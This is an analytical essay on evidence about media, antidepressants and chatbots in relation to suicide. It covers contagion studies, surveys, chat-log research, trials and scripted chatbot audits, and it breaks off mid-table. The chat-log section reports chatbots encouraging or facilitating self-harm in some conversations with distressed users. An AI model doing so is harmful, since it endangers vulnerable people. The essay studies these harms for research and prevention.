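Much of the disagreement is about the forecast. Suicides among 10- to 17-year-olds averaged 116.3 a month before the release and 149.6 a month from April to December 2017, or about 1,346 in those nine months. The number of extra deaths depends on how many of the 1,346 one would have expected anyway:

| Expected suicides per month without the series | Extra deaths, April to December 2017 |
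|---|---|
| 116 (the earlier average, ignoring the trend) | 299 |
| 128 (implied by the forecast of Bridge and colleagues) | 195 |
| 141 (10 per cent above that forecast) | 80 |
| 150 (17 per cent above that forecast) | 0 |

Romer argues that the forecast was too low because it extended a straight line when the rise in suicides among boys was accelerating. Among young men aged 15 to 19, the rate rose by 20 per cent between 2016 and 2017, an increase Romer thinks is too large for one television series to have caused. That is plausible, but the 20 per cent cannot serve as a baseline, because it includes any deaths the series caused.

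The timing of the deaths supports Romer. Of the 195 deaths, 137 came after April, and one of the three months significantly above the forecast was December, long after people had stopped posting about the series. A steepening trend would explain this better than a drama most viewers had finished in the spring.

Bridge and colleagues give a 95 per cent interval of 168 to 222 for the extra deaths, which is too narrow. It matches 195 ± 1.96 × √195, which counts only random variation in the 195 extra deaths. All 1,346 deaths vary randomly, and allowing for that gives 195 ± 1.96 × √1,346, or about 123 to 267. Even this wider interval assumes that the forecast was exactly right, which is the main point in dispute.

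A later meta-analysis, *Systematic review and meta-analyses of suicidal outcomes following fictional portrayals of suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Kirchner and colleagues, 2021), gave March, the month before the release, its own term in the model. Combining the American data with a study from Ontario, it found a rate ratio of 1.18 (1.09 to 1.27). This is the best single estimate available, and chance is unlikely to explain it. But the researchers who led the two original studies also worked on the meta-analysis, and a separate term for March does not remove the effect of whatever caused the March rise if that continued into April. The series probably contributed to some deaths in the spring of 2017, but the figure of 195 is not reliable.

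### Nobody knows who watched

These are ecological studies, which compare whole populations without data on which individuals watched the series. Some of the young people who died that April may never have seen it, and in principle all of the extra deaths could have been among them.

A rate ratio of 1.29 implies that about 22 of every 100 suicides among young people in April were in excess of the expected number (0.29/1.29). Suppose that the series caused all of these extra deaths, and only among viewers. If all 100 young people had watched it, the attributable fraction for each would be 22 per cent, well short of what a civil court requires. If only 40 had watched it, the fraction would be 55 per cent (22/40) for each of them and zero for the rest. The national figures would be the same in both cases. Even a parent who knew that their child had watched every episode would not know which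 fraction applied, and neither fraction could identify which 22 deaths the series had caused. The excess is also a net figure, so if the series prevented some suicides, it contributed to more deaths than the excess.

Studies of viewers fill part of this gap, though none of them measured deaths. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues summarise several in their 2019 paper. One covered 87 young people who had come to an emergency department because they were suicidal. About half had seen the series, and 51 per cent of those said it had increased their risk, especially if they identified with the main character. In a survey of 21,062 adolescents on Facebook who liked the series, 16.5 per cent of those who already had suicidal thoughts reported more of them after watching, while 59.2 per cent reported fewer. Recruiting people in crisis favoured the first result, and recruiting fans favoured the second.

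A survey that questioned people before and after the second season avoids some of this. Romer, who helped run it, reports that vulnerable people who watched the whole season were less suicidal afterwards than those who watched none of it, while those who stopped partway through fared worse. Romer interprets this as evidence that the season both protected and harmed viewers. But viewers who were getting worse for other reasons may have been more likely to stop watching, so the series may not have caused their worse outcomes. *Towards the Influence of Media on Suicidality*, a systematic review of 27 articles on the series, also found both helpful and harmful outcomes, and warns that the studies' methods limit what they can show about cause.

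### From a broadcast to a chatbot

The series released the same thirteen episodes to everybody on one date, whereas chatbots reached people gradually. An interrupted time series removes gradual change as part of the trend, so it would not detect a slow rise or fall in the suicide rate caused by growing chatbot use. The launch or withdrawal of a particular model is more like a release date. Timing is also harder to define for an individual. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, an article on chatbots and mental health, argues that a minority of users drift into a crisis over days or weeks, and that the risk rarely appears at a single tipping point.

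Users of the same chatbot also don't all see the same content. On the same night, one may receive a story about coping and another a harmful reply, and the average effect across both could be close to zero, as it was for general news reporting. What each user receives depends partly on what they type. A chatbot's reply changes with the user's distress and may then change that distress, whereas a television episode is the same however the viewer feels. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) describes feedback loops of this kind between chatbots and mental illness.

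This makes dose-response harder to interpret. Users choose how much they talk to a chatbot, and those in the worst state may talk the longest. A higher risk among people who spend more hours with a chatbot, or receive more replies that endorse suicide, would therefore not by itself show that the chatbot raised their risk. Phillips's newspaper readers, by contrast, had no control over how prominently an editor displayed a story. The nearest equivalent for chatbots would be a change the company made to the replies for reasons unrelated to how its users were feeling.

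The three explanations for contagion suggest what to look for in a chat log. Information is the most direct parallel, since a chatbot, like a news report, can bring a method to mind. Normalisation would appear as replies that treat suicide as a reasonable way out, which is how Adam Raine's parents read some of what ChatGPT wrote. Identification fits less well, because contagion research is about identifying with someone who has died. A chatbot usually presents itself as a listener, and a user is more likely to trust it or become attached to it. Imitation in the strict sense requires another suicide to imitate, and most of these conversations don't mention one. A chatbot could also tell a story of recovery and, unlike a newspaper, fit it to the person's situation.

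Applying the 13 per cent from celebrity reports, or the 18 per cent from *13 Reasons Why*, to people who use chatbots would therefore be a mistake. Both figures cover a whole population or age group, including people who never came across the story, in the weeks or months after it appeared. They make it more believable that words and images can affect whether people die by suicide, which is relevant to general causation, but the effect of a private conversation could be larger, smaller or in the opposite direction.

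Contagion research applies more directly to news about chatbot deaths. Wide coverage of the suicide of a teenager who had confided in ChatGPT is like any other suicide coverage, and it may reach many people who use ChatGPT. If suicides rose in the following weeks, the coverage might be the cause rather than the chatbot, and a researcher who looked only at users could easily confuse the two.

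## Chatbot users: what case reports, surveys, usage counts and chat logs show

Much of what the public knows about harm to chatbot users also comes from news stories. In *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026) collected 71 news articles about 36 cases in which someone's mental health reportedly worsened after they used a chatbot. They searched Google News in English and French and screened the first hundred results of each search. All the articles appeared between September 2025 and January 2026. Of the 45 articles for which the researchers recorded information about legal action, 42 mentioned a lawsuit.

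### Case reports

The percentages in this review are shares of articles, not people. Suicide was the outcome in 35 of the 61 articles with a recorded outcome, but there were fewer than 35 deaths if several newspapers covered the same person. Death was the outcome in 19 of 21 articles about minors and 17 of 35 about adults, which may be because a few teenagers whose parents sued received heavy coverage. Several of the searches also included the word "suicide", so they were bound to find many suicides. These figures can't show how often chatbot users die, or whether teenagers are at greater risk than adults.

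The main evidence was chat logs or screenshots in 34 of the 61 articles, a relative's account in eight, a legal complaint in seven, and a police or medical document in one. Of the 61 articles, 33 used the word "alleged", 14 said that the chatbot "contributed to" the harm, and five said that it "caused" it, although Chung and colleagues had expected many journalists to claim more than their evidence supported. But only four of the 71 articles mentioned any alternative explanation, and 38 gave no information about whether the person had a history of mental illness. Readers who saw "alleged" could tell that the claim was unproven, but they usually weren't told what else might explain the death.

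Twenty articles placed the chatbot use within 48 hours of the outcome. That timing alone doesn't show that the chatbot contributed, because anyone who uses a chatbot every day will have used it within 48 hours of their death, whatever the cause.

The researchers see a "credible risk" because the stories consistently describe users falling into crisis after a chatbot seemed to understand or encourage them. This consistency would be fairly strong evidence if the stories came from 36 doctors who had never heard of one another.

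Journalists look for cases that resemble earlier ones, and lawyers reuse legal theories that have worked, so their accounts would probably be similar even if the cases were not.

A case report can show that a certain kind of conversation took place and suggest what to look for in other cases, but it seldom establishes a cause. Doctors take a report about a drug more seriously when the symptom disappears after the patient stops taking it and returns when the patient starts again, but nobody can make that check after a death. Reports from clinics at least include a medical history. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) cites a search of psychiatrists' notes that found 38 patients whose chatbot use may have harmed their mental health.

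### What 14.7 per cent of teenagers reported

Surveys can reach people unknown to journalists and lawyers. Sameer Hinduja and Justin Patchin surveyed 3,466 Americans aged 13 to 17 about 13 kinds of bad experience with chatbots. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (Nagata, Hur and colleagues, 2026) reports that 14.7 per cent said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves, and 13.0 per cent said one had encouraged suicidal thoughts.

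The study's abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Why Young Teens Are Vulnerable to Conversational AI*, says less definitely that these teenagers were "exposed to self-harm and suicidal messages". A chatbot could expose a teenager to such a message in a story it wrote on request, without encouraging self-harm. But the abstract also lists "promotion of self-harm or violence" among the experiences the survey covered, so "encouraged" may be a fair paraphrase. The exact wording of the survey question would settle this.

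It is also unclear whether the 14.7 per cent is a share of chatbot users or of everyone surveyed. *60% of U.S. Teens Have Tried AI Chatbots, 11.4% Use Them Daily*, the announcement from Hinduja's university, Florida Atlantic, says in one place that "nearly half of users" reported harms and in another that nearly half of "the teens surveyed" did. About 2,090 of the 3,466 teenagers had ever used a chatbot. If the figure refers to users, about 307 teenagers reported messages about self-harm, or 9 per cent of everyone surveyed. If it refers to the whole sample, about 510 did, or 24 per cent of users. The lower number is more likely, because the abstract also says that 85 per cent gave entertainment as a reason for using chatbots, which can only be a share of users.

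Boys, 13-year-olds, and white and heterosexual teenagers reported most of the harms more often than other teenagers did. The result for heterosexual teenagers surprised the researchers, since earlier studies had found that LGBTQ+ teenagers face more risks online. Perhaps some boys try to provoke a chatbot to see what it will say. Some teenagers also give joke answers to anonymous surveys, which can greatly inflate the figures for uncommon experiences.

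The survey is reasonable evidence that a good many American teenagers believe a chatbot has sent them harmful messages about self-harm. It did not measure what they did afterwards, so even if every answer was accurate, it cannot show whether any of them harmed themselves as a result.

### Users who say that chatbots helped

McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026) surveyed Americans aged 12 to 21 for *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*. HealthDay's *AI chatbots often used by teens for mental health advice* reports that 19.2 per cent had used chatbots for mental health advice in 2025, that 91.7 per cent of these users found the advice somewhat or very helpful, and that 63.3 per cent had told nobody about this use. An investigator who interviewed only a user's parents and friends would therefore often miss it.

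The 91.7 per cent figure excludes anyone who died, and people can find advice helpful without being safer. Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues (2026), in *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, worry that warm, validating replies may persuade young people that they are getting enough help, and so lead them to put off talking to a parent or a professional.

In a survey that Bethanie Maples and colleagues published in 2024, 3 per cent of student Replika users, about 30 people, said that the chatbot had halted their suicidal thoughts. This is still the most striking claim of benefit, but the survey concerned a version of Replika built on GPT-3, a language model that is now several generations old. Zuromski and colleagues describe what appears to be the same result as users reporting that an AI companion had prevented a suicide attempt. That is a stronger claim, since most people who have suicidal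 thoughts do not attempt suicide.

The students were also judging what would have happened to them without the chatbot, much as bereaved parents do when they say that their child would have lived. Accepting one kind of testimony as proof while dismissing the other would be inconsistent.

### Following the same people over time

One-time surveys usually find that people who turn to chatbots for emotional support have worse mental health. University of Ottawa's *uOttawa study finds AI use for emotional support may signal youth distress* describes a survey of 39,761 Ontario students in grades 4 to 12. The 8,408 who had asked a chatbot for help with feelings or relationships were significantly more likely to have serious emotional problems and to feel isolated. If distress makes students more likely to turn to chatbots, it would produce this result even if the chatbots did no harm.

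Nagata and colleagues describe a study, published in 2024, that questioned the same Chinese adolescents more than once. It used a cross-lagged model, which in outline fits two equations:

later distress = *a* × earlier distress + *b* × earlier dependence on AI

later dependence on AI = *c* × earlier dependence on AI + *d* × earlier distress

If dependence on AI makes teenagers more distressed, *b* should be above zero, and if distress makes them more dependent, *d* should be above zero. The researchers found that depression and anxiety predicted later dependence, but dependence did not predict worse mental health later. Distressed teenagers used AI more to escape their feelings and find company, which helped explain the link.

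This study is some of the better evidence that distress tends to come first. It is weaker evidence that chatbots are harmless, because dependence on AI differs from receiving a dangerous reply, and it did not measure suicide.

As of August 2026, Zuromski and colleagues knew of no study that had followed young people over time to see how chatbots affected their risk of suicide. (All four work for Crisis Text Line, which offers support from human counsellors by text message, so they have some interest in the subject. But anyone could refute the statement by naming such a study.)

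A large part of the problem is that the studies are too small to measure effects on suicide. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year, which is a respectable size for a study of loneliness. At the American suicide rate of about 14 per 100,000 a year, one would expect 0.28 suicides among 2,000 people, so a study of this size would most likely record none, whether or not chatbots affected the risk.

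### Counting users who mention suicide

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Gülen writes in *Pew Research reveals significant racial gaps in teen AI chatbot usage* that over a million people a week may discuss self-harm with ChatGPT.

Estimates of this kind depend on software to classify the conversations, because there are too many for people to read. Moore and colleagues, who built a similar tool, recommend "a healthy uncertainty" about the resulting proportions. Their software marked 81 messages as expressing suicidal or self-harm thoughts. Two researchers checked all 81 and agreed with the software on 69.

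A small error rate can greatly distort a count of something rare. Among 100 million users, 0.15 per cent is 150,000 people. If the software wrongly flagged one in every thousand users who had no suicidal intent, about 100,000 of those 150,000 would be false alarms. It would also miss people who used a euphemism. These errors shift the figure in opposite directions, so without knowing their sizes one cannot say whether 0.15 per cent is too high or too low.

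An accurate count would still measure only what people tell ChatGPT. *An Examination of Generative AI Response to Suicide Inquires* reports that 20 per cent of American high school students surveyed in 2023 had seriously considered suicide, and almost 10 per cent had attempted it, so any chatbot popular with teenagers will receive many messages about suicide. A fall in the count could mean either that fewer users were suicidal or that more of them had stopped mentioning it.

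### How many users would die anyway

Suppose that a chatbot has 100 million weekly users, that they die by suicide at the general American rate, and that the chatbot has no effect on anyone. The expected number of suicides among them is

100,000,000 × 14 / 100,000 = 14,000 a year, or about 270 a week.

One would expect nearly 5,000 suicides among 100 million users over the eighteen weeks in which the 71 news articles appeared. Many of the people who died would have used the chatbot in their last days, and some would have told it how they felt. A list of a few dozen users who died is therefore not evidence that the chatbot raised the suicide rate, however disturbing the individual conversations are.

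The calculation also cannot show that the chatbot has no effect, because it assumes this from the start. If the chatbot increased the risk by 10 per cent, there would be about 297 deaths a week instead of 270, or about 1,400 more a year. Chance alone would make the weekly number vary between about 240 and 300, so nobody would notice the difference in a single week.

A full year of data would reduce the effect of chance, but not the uncertainty about the expected rate. Users of a particular chatbot may be younger, lonelier or better educated than the general population, and any of these differences could change their expected rate by more than 10 per cent. There is also no actual count to compare with the expected one, because death certificates do not record which chatbots a person used.

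The base rate also matters little in judging a particular death once investigators have the chat log. Most of the 270 people might have had ordinary conversations about work or recipes, while the chatbot encouraged one of them to attempt suicide.

### The logs of nineteen people

Moore and colleagues studied what chatbots wrote to 19 people, in 391,562 messages. Some participants volunteered through a survey, open from September 2025 to January 2026, for people who felt a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. The researchers advertised it through a private social media site, public announcements and word of mouth. Other logs came through the Human Line Project, a support organisation for people who have suffered emotional harm from AI. The researchers left out logs that were not in English, were hard to process or showed no evidence of delusions.

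The remaining participants had believed, for example, that they had invented faster-than-light travel or that their chatbot was conscious. One died by suicide while exchanging messages with a chatbot. Only four participants gave demographic details, and they were aged between 30 and 55. Most of the messages for which the model is known involved GPT-4o, which Adam Raine also used.

A language model read each message along with the three before it and decided which of 28 descriptions applied. For the 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm, the researchers then looked at how the chatbot responded:

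- It acknowledged the user's painful feelings in 66.2 per cent of cases.
- It discouraged self-harm or referred the user to outside help in 56.4 per cent.
- It encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9 per cent.

These percentages add up to more than 100 because a chatbot could do more than one of these things. The 43.6 per cent of cases without discouragement or a referral were not all harmful, since some replies were merely sympathetic or beside the point. A referral is not necessarily effective either. Zuromski and colleagues cite interviews with adults who had used chatbots in a crisis, none of whom reported calling a crisis line after the chatbot suggested it.

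The 9.9 per cent is about seven of the 69 cases, although none of the three percentages corresponds exactly to a whole number of cases. With so few cases, the 95 per cent interval from chance alone is roughly 5 to 20 per cent. The true uncertainty is larger, because several messages may come from the same person on the same night.

The coding may also contain errors. The researchers checked all the users' suicidal messages by hand, but don't describe checking every reply. In a test sample covering all 28 descriptions, the model marked 299 messages as matching, and a majority of the human raters agreed on only 183 of them. Agreement varied a good deal between descriptions, so the share of harmful replies that were misclassified could be higher or lower than the roughly four in ten in this sample. Only about seven replies were coded as harmful, so a few mistakes would change the percentage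 considerably.

### What selection does to the figures

A study that recruits people because they were harmed tends to find a higher rate of harmful replies than users in general receive. In an invented example, 10,000 users tell a chatbot that they are suicidal, and 100 of them (1 per cent) receive a reply encouraging self-harm. Of those 100, 20 later report psychological harm, as do 99 of the other 9,900. A study that recruited all 119 people reporting harm would find that 20 of them, or 17 per cent, had received such a reply. That figure is accurate for the people studied, but it is about 17 times the rate among all 10,000 users.

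In this example, the replies made harm more likely. But the percentage could be too high even if the replies had no effect, because people who receive a shocking reply have more reason to keep the log and contact a researcher. A high percentage among volunteers is therefore not enough to conclude that the replies caused the harm.

Selection can also hide harm. The logs of people who died are included only if a relative finds and shares them. This study would also have left out someone who was in despair but not deluded, as Adam Raine seems to have been. People whom a chatbot helped through a crisis have no reason to join a support group for those it harmed, so neither the 56.4 per cent nor the 9.9 per cent is representative of chatbots in general.

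The chat logs show that chatbots have sometimes encouraged or facilitated self-harm in conversations with real, distressed users, not only in scripted tests. A handful of clear cases is enough to establish this, however the researchers found them. But the logs did not include diagnoses or records of what the users did next, so they cannot show how often self-harm followed such a reply, still less how often it would not have happened without the reply.

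Records from people who weren't selected because they had been harmed would better show how common such replies are. Maheux (2026) used passive sensing, which collects data automatically from people's devices, to study young people's conversations with AI. Some of these conversations involved sex, romance or violence, especially among younger users. Maheux recommends combining such records with measures of well-being, which would let researchers compare what a chatbot wrote with how the user felt afterwards.

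## Randomised trials: antidepressants in 2004 and chatbots since 2025

Surveys and chat logs cannot separate a chatbot's effect on people from the effect of the distress that led them to use it. Studies of antidepressants had the same problem, because doctors prescribe the drugs to people who are already at risk of suicide. In *What Do Patient-Level Studies Tell Us About Antidepressants and Suicide Risk?*, the psychiatrists Dawson and Pies (2026) call this confounding by indication. It is the same as confounding by distress, except that a doctor decides who gets the product.

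### How regulators tested antidepressants

The suspicion that antidepressants could cause suicidal thoughts began with case reports. In 1990, American psychiatrists described six depressed patients who became intensely preoccupied with suicide after starting a new antidepressant. Because depression itself causes such thoughts, these six cases could not show whether the drug had caused them.

Drug companies had better evidence in their files, because they had tested antidepressants against placebos in children and teenagers. *Duty to Warn* (Spielmans, Spence-Sing and Parry, 2020) notes that many of these trials were unpublished. Andrew Mosholder, an epidemiologist at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), reviewed 22 of them, covering 4,250 young patients. According to MDedge, a medical news site, he found that those given antidepressants were nearly twice as likely to become suicidal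 as those given a placebo. The FDA cancelled his testimony at a hearing in February 2004 to allow further analysis, and Congress investigated the decision.

Doctors in different trials had recorded events inconsistently, so one might report an accidental injury where another would report a suicide attempt. A doctor who guessed from side effects that a patient was on the drug might also describe the same event differently. The FDA therefore had experts at Columbia University reclassify the reports under a single scheme, without knowing which treatment each patient had received. Blind coders still make mistakes, but they make them about equally in both groups, which usually hides a real difference instead of creating a false one. They also cannot classify events that nobody reported, and if side effects brought patients on the drug to the clinic more often, their doctors had more chances to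 hear about suicidal thoughts.

The FDA then pooled 24 trials of up to four months each, with more than 4,400 patients. The agency's *Suicidality in Children and Adolescents Being Treated With Antidepressant Medications* reports that 4 per cent of patients on antidepressants had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, against 2 per cent on placebo, and that nobody died by suicide. The published analysis put the relative risk at 1.95 (95 per cent interval 1.28 to 2.98). Only one trial showed a significant increase by itself, and four recorded no suicidal events, so no single company's results would have settled the question. On 15 October 2004, the FDA ordered manufacturers to add a boxed warning, its most prominent kind.

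The attributable fraction is 0.95/1.95, or 49 per cent. If a court treated that as the probability of causation, a young patient who became suicidal on an antidepressant would fall just short of 50 per cent. The interval around the relative risk corresponds to attributable fractions of 22 to 66 per cent, and the fraction is only a minimum for the probability of causation.

### What randomisation does and does not fix

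In these trials, chance decided who got the drug. A severely depressed teenager was as likely to be in one group as the other, and so was a teenager with a violent father, even if no questionnaire had uncovered it. Randomisation therefore balances the groups even on factors that researchers haven't measured, which adjusting for distress cannot do. The groups may still differ by chance, but the 95 per cent interval allows for that.

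Randomisation protects against bias only as long as researchers compare the groups that chance created. Spielmans and colleagues describe a publicly funded trial in which 439 depressed teenagers received an antidepressant, a placebo, talking therapy, or the drug and therapy together. In the first twelve weeks, 10 of the 109 on the drug alone had a suicidal event, against 3 of the 112 on placebo. A later paper from the same trial covered 36 weeks and reported 16 patients with events in the drug group and 12 in the placebo group. Nine of those 12 were taking an antidepressant when the event happened. Five had started it after the placebo phase ended, and four had dropped out during that phase and obtained it elsewhere.

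Spielmans and colleagues object that this way of counting hides the drug's risk. They are right about the five. The other four are harder to classify, because a teenager who was getting worse on placebo would have had more reason to leave and seek medication. Excluding those four would bring back some of the confounding that randomisation removed. This problem would arise constantly in a chatbot trial, since anyone assigned to go without a chatbot can open one on their phone.

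No suicides occurred among the 4,400 patients, but this is weak evidence that the drugs were safe, because the true risk could still have been as high as about 70 per 100,000 during a trial. Most of the trials also excluded actively suicidal patients, and clinicians saw the participants often. A doubling of suicidal thoughts and behaviour does not show that deaths doubled either.

The effect also depended on age. In a later review of 295 trials with 77,000 adults, antidepressants led to five more cases of suicidal thoughts or behaviour per 1,000 people aged 18 to 24, and six fewer per 1,000 people aged 65 and over, according to Scientific American's *Risks and Benefits Collide in Expanded Suicide Warning for Antidepressants*. There was little difference between those ages. An average over all adults would have hidden both effects, and a chatbot trial that enrolled only adults could miss an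 effect on teenagers.

### Did the warning cost lives?

Some researchers came to suspect that the warning itself had led to deaths by discouraging treatment. Soumerai and colleagues, in *Intended And Unintended Outcomes After FDA Pediatric Antidepressant Warnings* (2024), found 34 studies of what followed the FDA's warnings and kept the eleven with the strongest designs. The warnings were meant to make doctors watch young patients more closely, but the one study that measured this found no evidence that they did. Several others found that young people received less mental health care. Suicides and a proxy for suicide attempts then rose markedly.

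Spielmans and colleagues had already rejected earlier research of this kind. One study blamed the boxed warning for a rise in youth suicides between 2003 and 2004, although the FDA ordered the warning only in October 2004. This objection is not decisive, because the agency had published milder advisories since 2003. Another study linked suicide attempts to a fall of less than one percentage point in prescribing. These studies have the same weakness as the research on *13 Reasons Why*, because they do not show whether the young people who died had gone untreated. The newer data that Spielmans and colleagues cite, in which prescriptions and youth suicides rose together, also have this weakness.

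Antidepressants could make a few young people suicidal in the first weeks and keep others alive over the following years. If so, an accurate warning could still lead to more deaths by discouraging treatment. Dawson and Pies conclude from 13 studies that the drugs protect adults overall and do not increase suicides among the young, but only four of the studies used data from randomised trials. An article from the Cato Institute, an American think tank, urges the FDA to remove the warning. Britain's medicines regulator, by contrast, announced on 15 October that patient leaflets would carry a new boxed warning, while stressing that it did not want to discourage use (MHRA, 2026). A rule that kept suicidal people away from chatbots would need the same scrutiny, since some may have nobody else to talk to.

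### What chatbot trials have measured

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published the best-known chatbot trial in 2025. It lasted four weeks and had 981 adult participants. The researchers randomly assigned them to nine groups, each combining a mode (text, neutral voice or expressive voice) with a type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). They asked everyone to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The trial measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. It did not measure suicidal thoughts, so the results cannot show how chatbot use affected people who had them.

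The revised paper reports no significant effect of the assigned conditions, but people who used ChatGPT more did worse. The amount of use was not randomly assigned, so this finding is observational even though the trial was randomised, and lonely people may have chatted longer. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether ChatGPT made anyone lonelier than they would otherwise have been.

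A Dartmouth College trial, also from 2025, did have such a group. It tested Therabot, a chatbot built to deliver therapy, in 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. About half used it for four weeks while the rest waited. Depressive symptoms fell by an average of 51 per cent among Therabot's users, far more than among those waiting. But people on a waiting list know they are getting nothing, which can make a treatment look better than it is. The trial also excluded people with active suicidal thoughts, and staff monitored the conversations so that they could step in. It is therefore good evidence for a supervised therapy program but much weaker evidence about an assistant used without supervision.

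Suicidal people did take part in an earlier pilot trial of Jaspr Health, an app with a chatbot guide for patients in emergency departments. Of 31 acutely suicidal patients, 14 used the app and 17 received the usual care. Two hours later, the app users reported receiving more of the recommended suicide prevention care and were less distressed. Elbarbary and colleagues rate the trial's methods as the best of the eleven studies in their 2026 review, and it is the only randomised trial among them. None of the four studies they added when they updated their search was a randomised trial. The Jaspr Health trial shows that researchers can include people in crisis if clinicians are close by, but it was too small and too short to show whether anyone was safer the following week.

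### How large a trial would have to be

Suppose that researchers randomly assigned people to use a chatbot or not, that 14 per 100,000 of those without it die by suicide each year, and that the chatbot raises this to 21, a relative risk of 1.5. By convention, researchers want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect (80 per cent power) and accept a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. With two equal groups, the standard formula gives

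deaths needed = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln 1.5)² ≈ 190.

The figure 1.96 corresponds to the 5 per cent and 0.84 to the 80 per cent. The average rate across the two groups would be 17.5 per 100,000, so

person-years needed = 190 / 0.000175 ≈ 1.1 million.

That means following about 1.1 million people for a year, with about 76 deaths in one group and 114 in the other. To detect a relative risk of 1.1, the trial would need about 3,450 deaths and more than 23 million person-years. The OpenAI and MIT trial covered about 75 person-years. At the general American suicide rate, researchers would have to run it nearly a hundred times to expect one suicide.

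Enrolling people at higher risk would reduce the size of the trial needed. *Antidepressants and Suicide Risk*, a review, reports that suicide rates in large analyses of antidepressant trials averaged 862 per 100,000 a year. At that rate, a trial would need about 18,000 person-years. But according to the review, the rate is exaggerated because it comes from scaling up trials of a few weeks to a full year.

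A chatbot company could easily reach the larger number, since 100 million users accumulate 1.1 million person-years in four days. A trial would have to run much longer, because any effect may take weeks to appear. The greater obstacle is that the company does not know which users have died.

### Outcomes that can stand in for death

Trials therefore usually measure something more common than suicide. If 2 per cent of the control group had a suicidal event, as in the placebo groups of the antidepressant trials, about 7,600 people would be enough to detect a relative risk of 1.5. Researchers could use any of these outcomes:

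- Suicidal thoughts reported on a questionnaire are common enough for a small trial, but most people who have them never attempt suicide.
- Suicide attempts and self-harm in hospital records are closer to death, but the records omit anyone who did not seek treatment.
- Contact with a crisis line, a doctor or a relative shows whether a referral worked, but not whether the person was safer for it.
- Messages to the chatbot cost almost nothing to collect, but they depend on what users are willing to disclose.

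Dawson and Pies object to combining thoughts and attempts in one measure of "suicidality". They cite a meta-analysis of more than 70 studies in which suicidal thoughts were a poor test for later suicide. Spielmans and colleagues answer that such thoughts predict later attempts in adolescents. Both can be true, because people with suicidal thoughts may have several times the usual risk even though the great majority of them survive.

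A good substitute for deaths must predict them, and the product's effect on the substitute must match its effect on deaths. With a chatbot, the two effects may differ. If the chatbot ended the conversation whenever someone mentioned suicide, users might learn not to mention it. Their messages would then suggest an improvement while their risk stayed the same or rose.

Two measures of the same outcome can also disagree. Blinded reviewers of a drug company's trials of one antidepressant in young people found suicide-related events in 3.4 per cent of patients on the drug and 0.9 per cent of those on placebo, but the suicide questions on the trials' depression scales showed no difference. Spielmans and colleagues conclude that the scales are insensitive, which seems likely, although patients on the drug may also have had more occasions to report an event. Researchers should therefore choose their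 main outcome before they see the results, so that they can't pick whichever measure suits them.

Researchers could pool several trials if they all recorded suicidal events in the same way. In January 2026 the FDA asked manufacturers to remove suicidality warnings from three weight-loss drugs after pooling 91 trials with 107,910 patients and finding no increase in suicidal thoughts or behaviour, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA moves to strike suicide risk warnings from 3 GLP-1s* (2026).

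### What researchers may randomise

Researchers cannot ethically send harmful replies to distressed people, but they can add a safeguard for a random half of users and keep the current protections for the other half. Such a trial would make roughly the same comparison as a court. It would not show whether chatbots as a whole raise or lower the number of suicides.

Work by Nepal and colleagues suggests one reply that a trial could test. When a user turns down a crisis line, a chatbot could ask what makes it hard to call, as suicide-prevention volunteers are taught to do. Of 8,818 chatbot replies that urged someone to seek help, only 173 (2 per cent) asked anything of the kind. Nobody knows whether the question would help, so neither group in the trial would get a treatment known to be worse.

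### Scripted audits

Those 8,818 replies come from a scripted audit, in which researchers send prepared messages to a chatbot and classify what it writes back. Audits are quick and put no one at risk, but they don't measure how the replies affect people.

Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, tested whether chatbots respond differently through an application programming interface (API) than in their companies' own apps. Developers use APIs to build chatbots into their own products, which can bypass protections that a company adds to its app. The researchers put 30 questions to five models, 100 times each by each route, for a total of 30,000 responses. For questions that clinicians had rated very high in risk, 24.8 per cent of API responses answered directly, compared with 4.6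 per cent of app responses. For high-risk questions, the figures were 80.1 per cent through the API and 48.4 per cent in the apps.

All 743 direct API answers to the very-high-risk questions came from three of the six questions, so a different choice of questions could have produced a very different percentage. ChatGPT also went against the trend. It answered those six questions directly once in 600 attempts through the API, but 35 times in its app. Direct answers are not always harmful, since someone asking for advice about suicidal thoughts may need one.

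Nepal and colleagues tested 17 chatbots in conversations of several messages, using their APIs, in September 2026. Each of the 2,550 conversations began with one of 15 statements, ranging from a passive wish to be dead to an intention to act. The scripted user then refused every suggestion of outside help, up to ten times, and finally changed the subject to medieval history.

The chatbots referred users to outside help in every conversation, and in 99.7 per cent of conversations they did so in the first reply. After that, Claude Opus 5.5 kept recommending help through an average of 0.01 refusals by the user, and Gemini 3.7 Flash through 9.94. The chatbots persisted through only 1.26 more refusals when users had expressed an intention to act than when they had a passive wish to die, but the odds that the chatbot would raise outside help again after the change of subject were ten times as high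 for users who intended to act.

The Claude models rarely repeated the referral, but they asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply to a refusal. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept repeating the referral but asked about safety in only 0.7 per cent of its replies after the change of subject. These results do not rank the models by safety, because it is not known which approach would keep more people alive. The results may also differ in the companies' apps, for the reason Cantor and colleagues found.

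*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested the public products instead, including companion apps. A language model played six people, from a teenager to an elderly widow, who were either thinking about suicide or planning it. It held 960 conversations of 20 turns each. A second model, GPT-5.4, marked nine kinds of harmful behaviour in the replies, such as glorifying suicide, shaming the user or discouraging contact with other people.

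| Product | Conversations with five or more instances of harmful behaviour |
|---|---|
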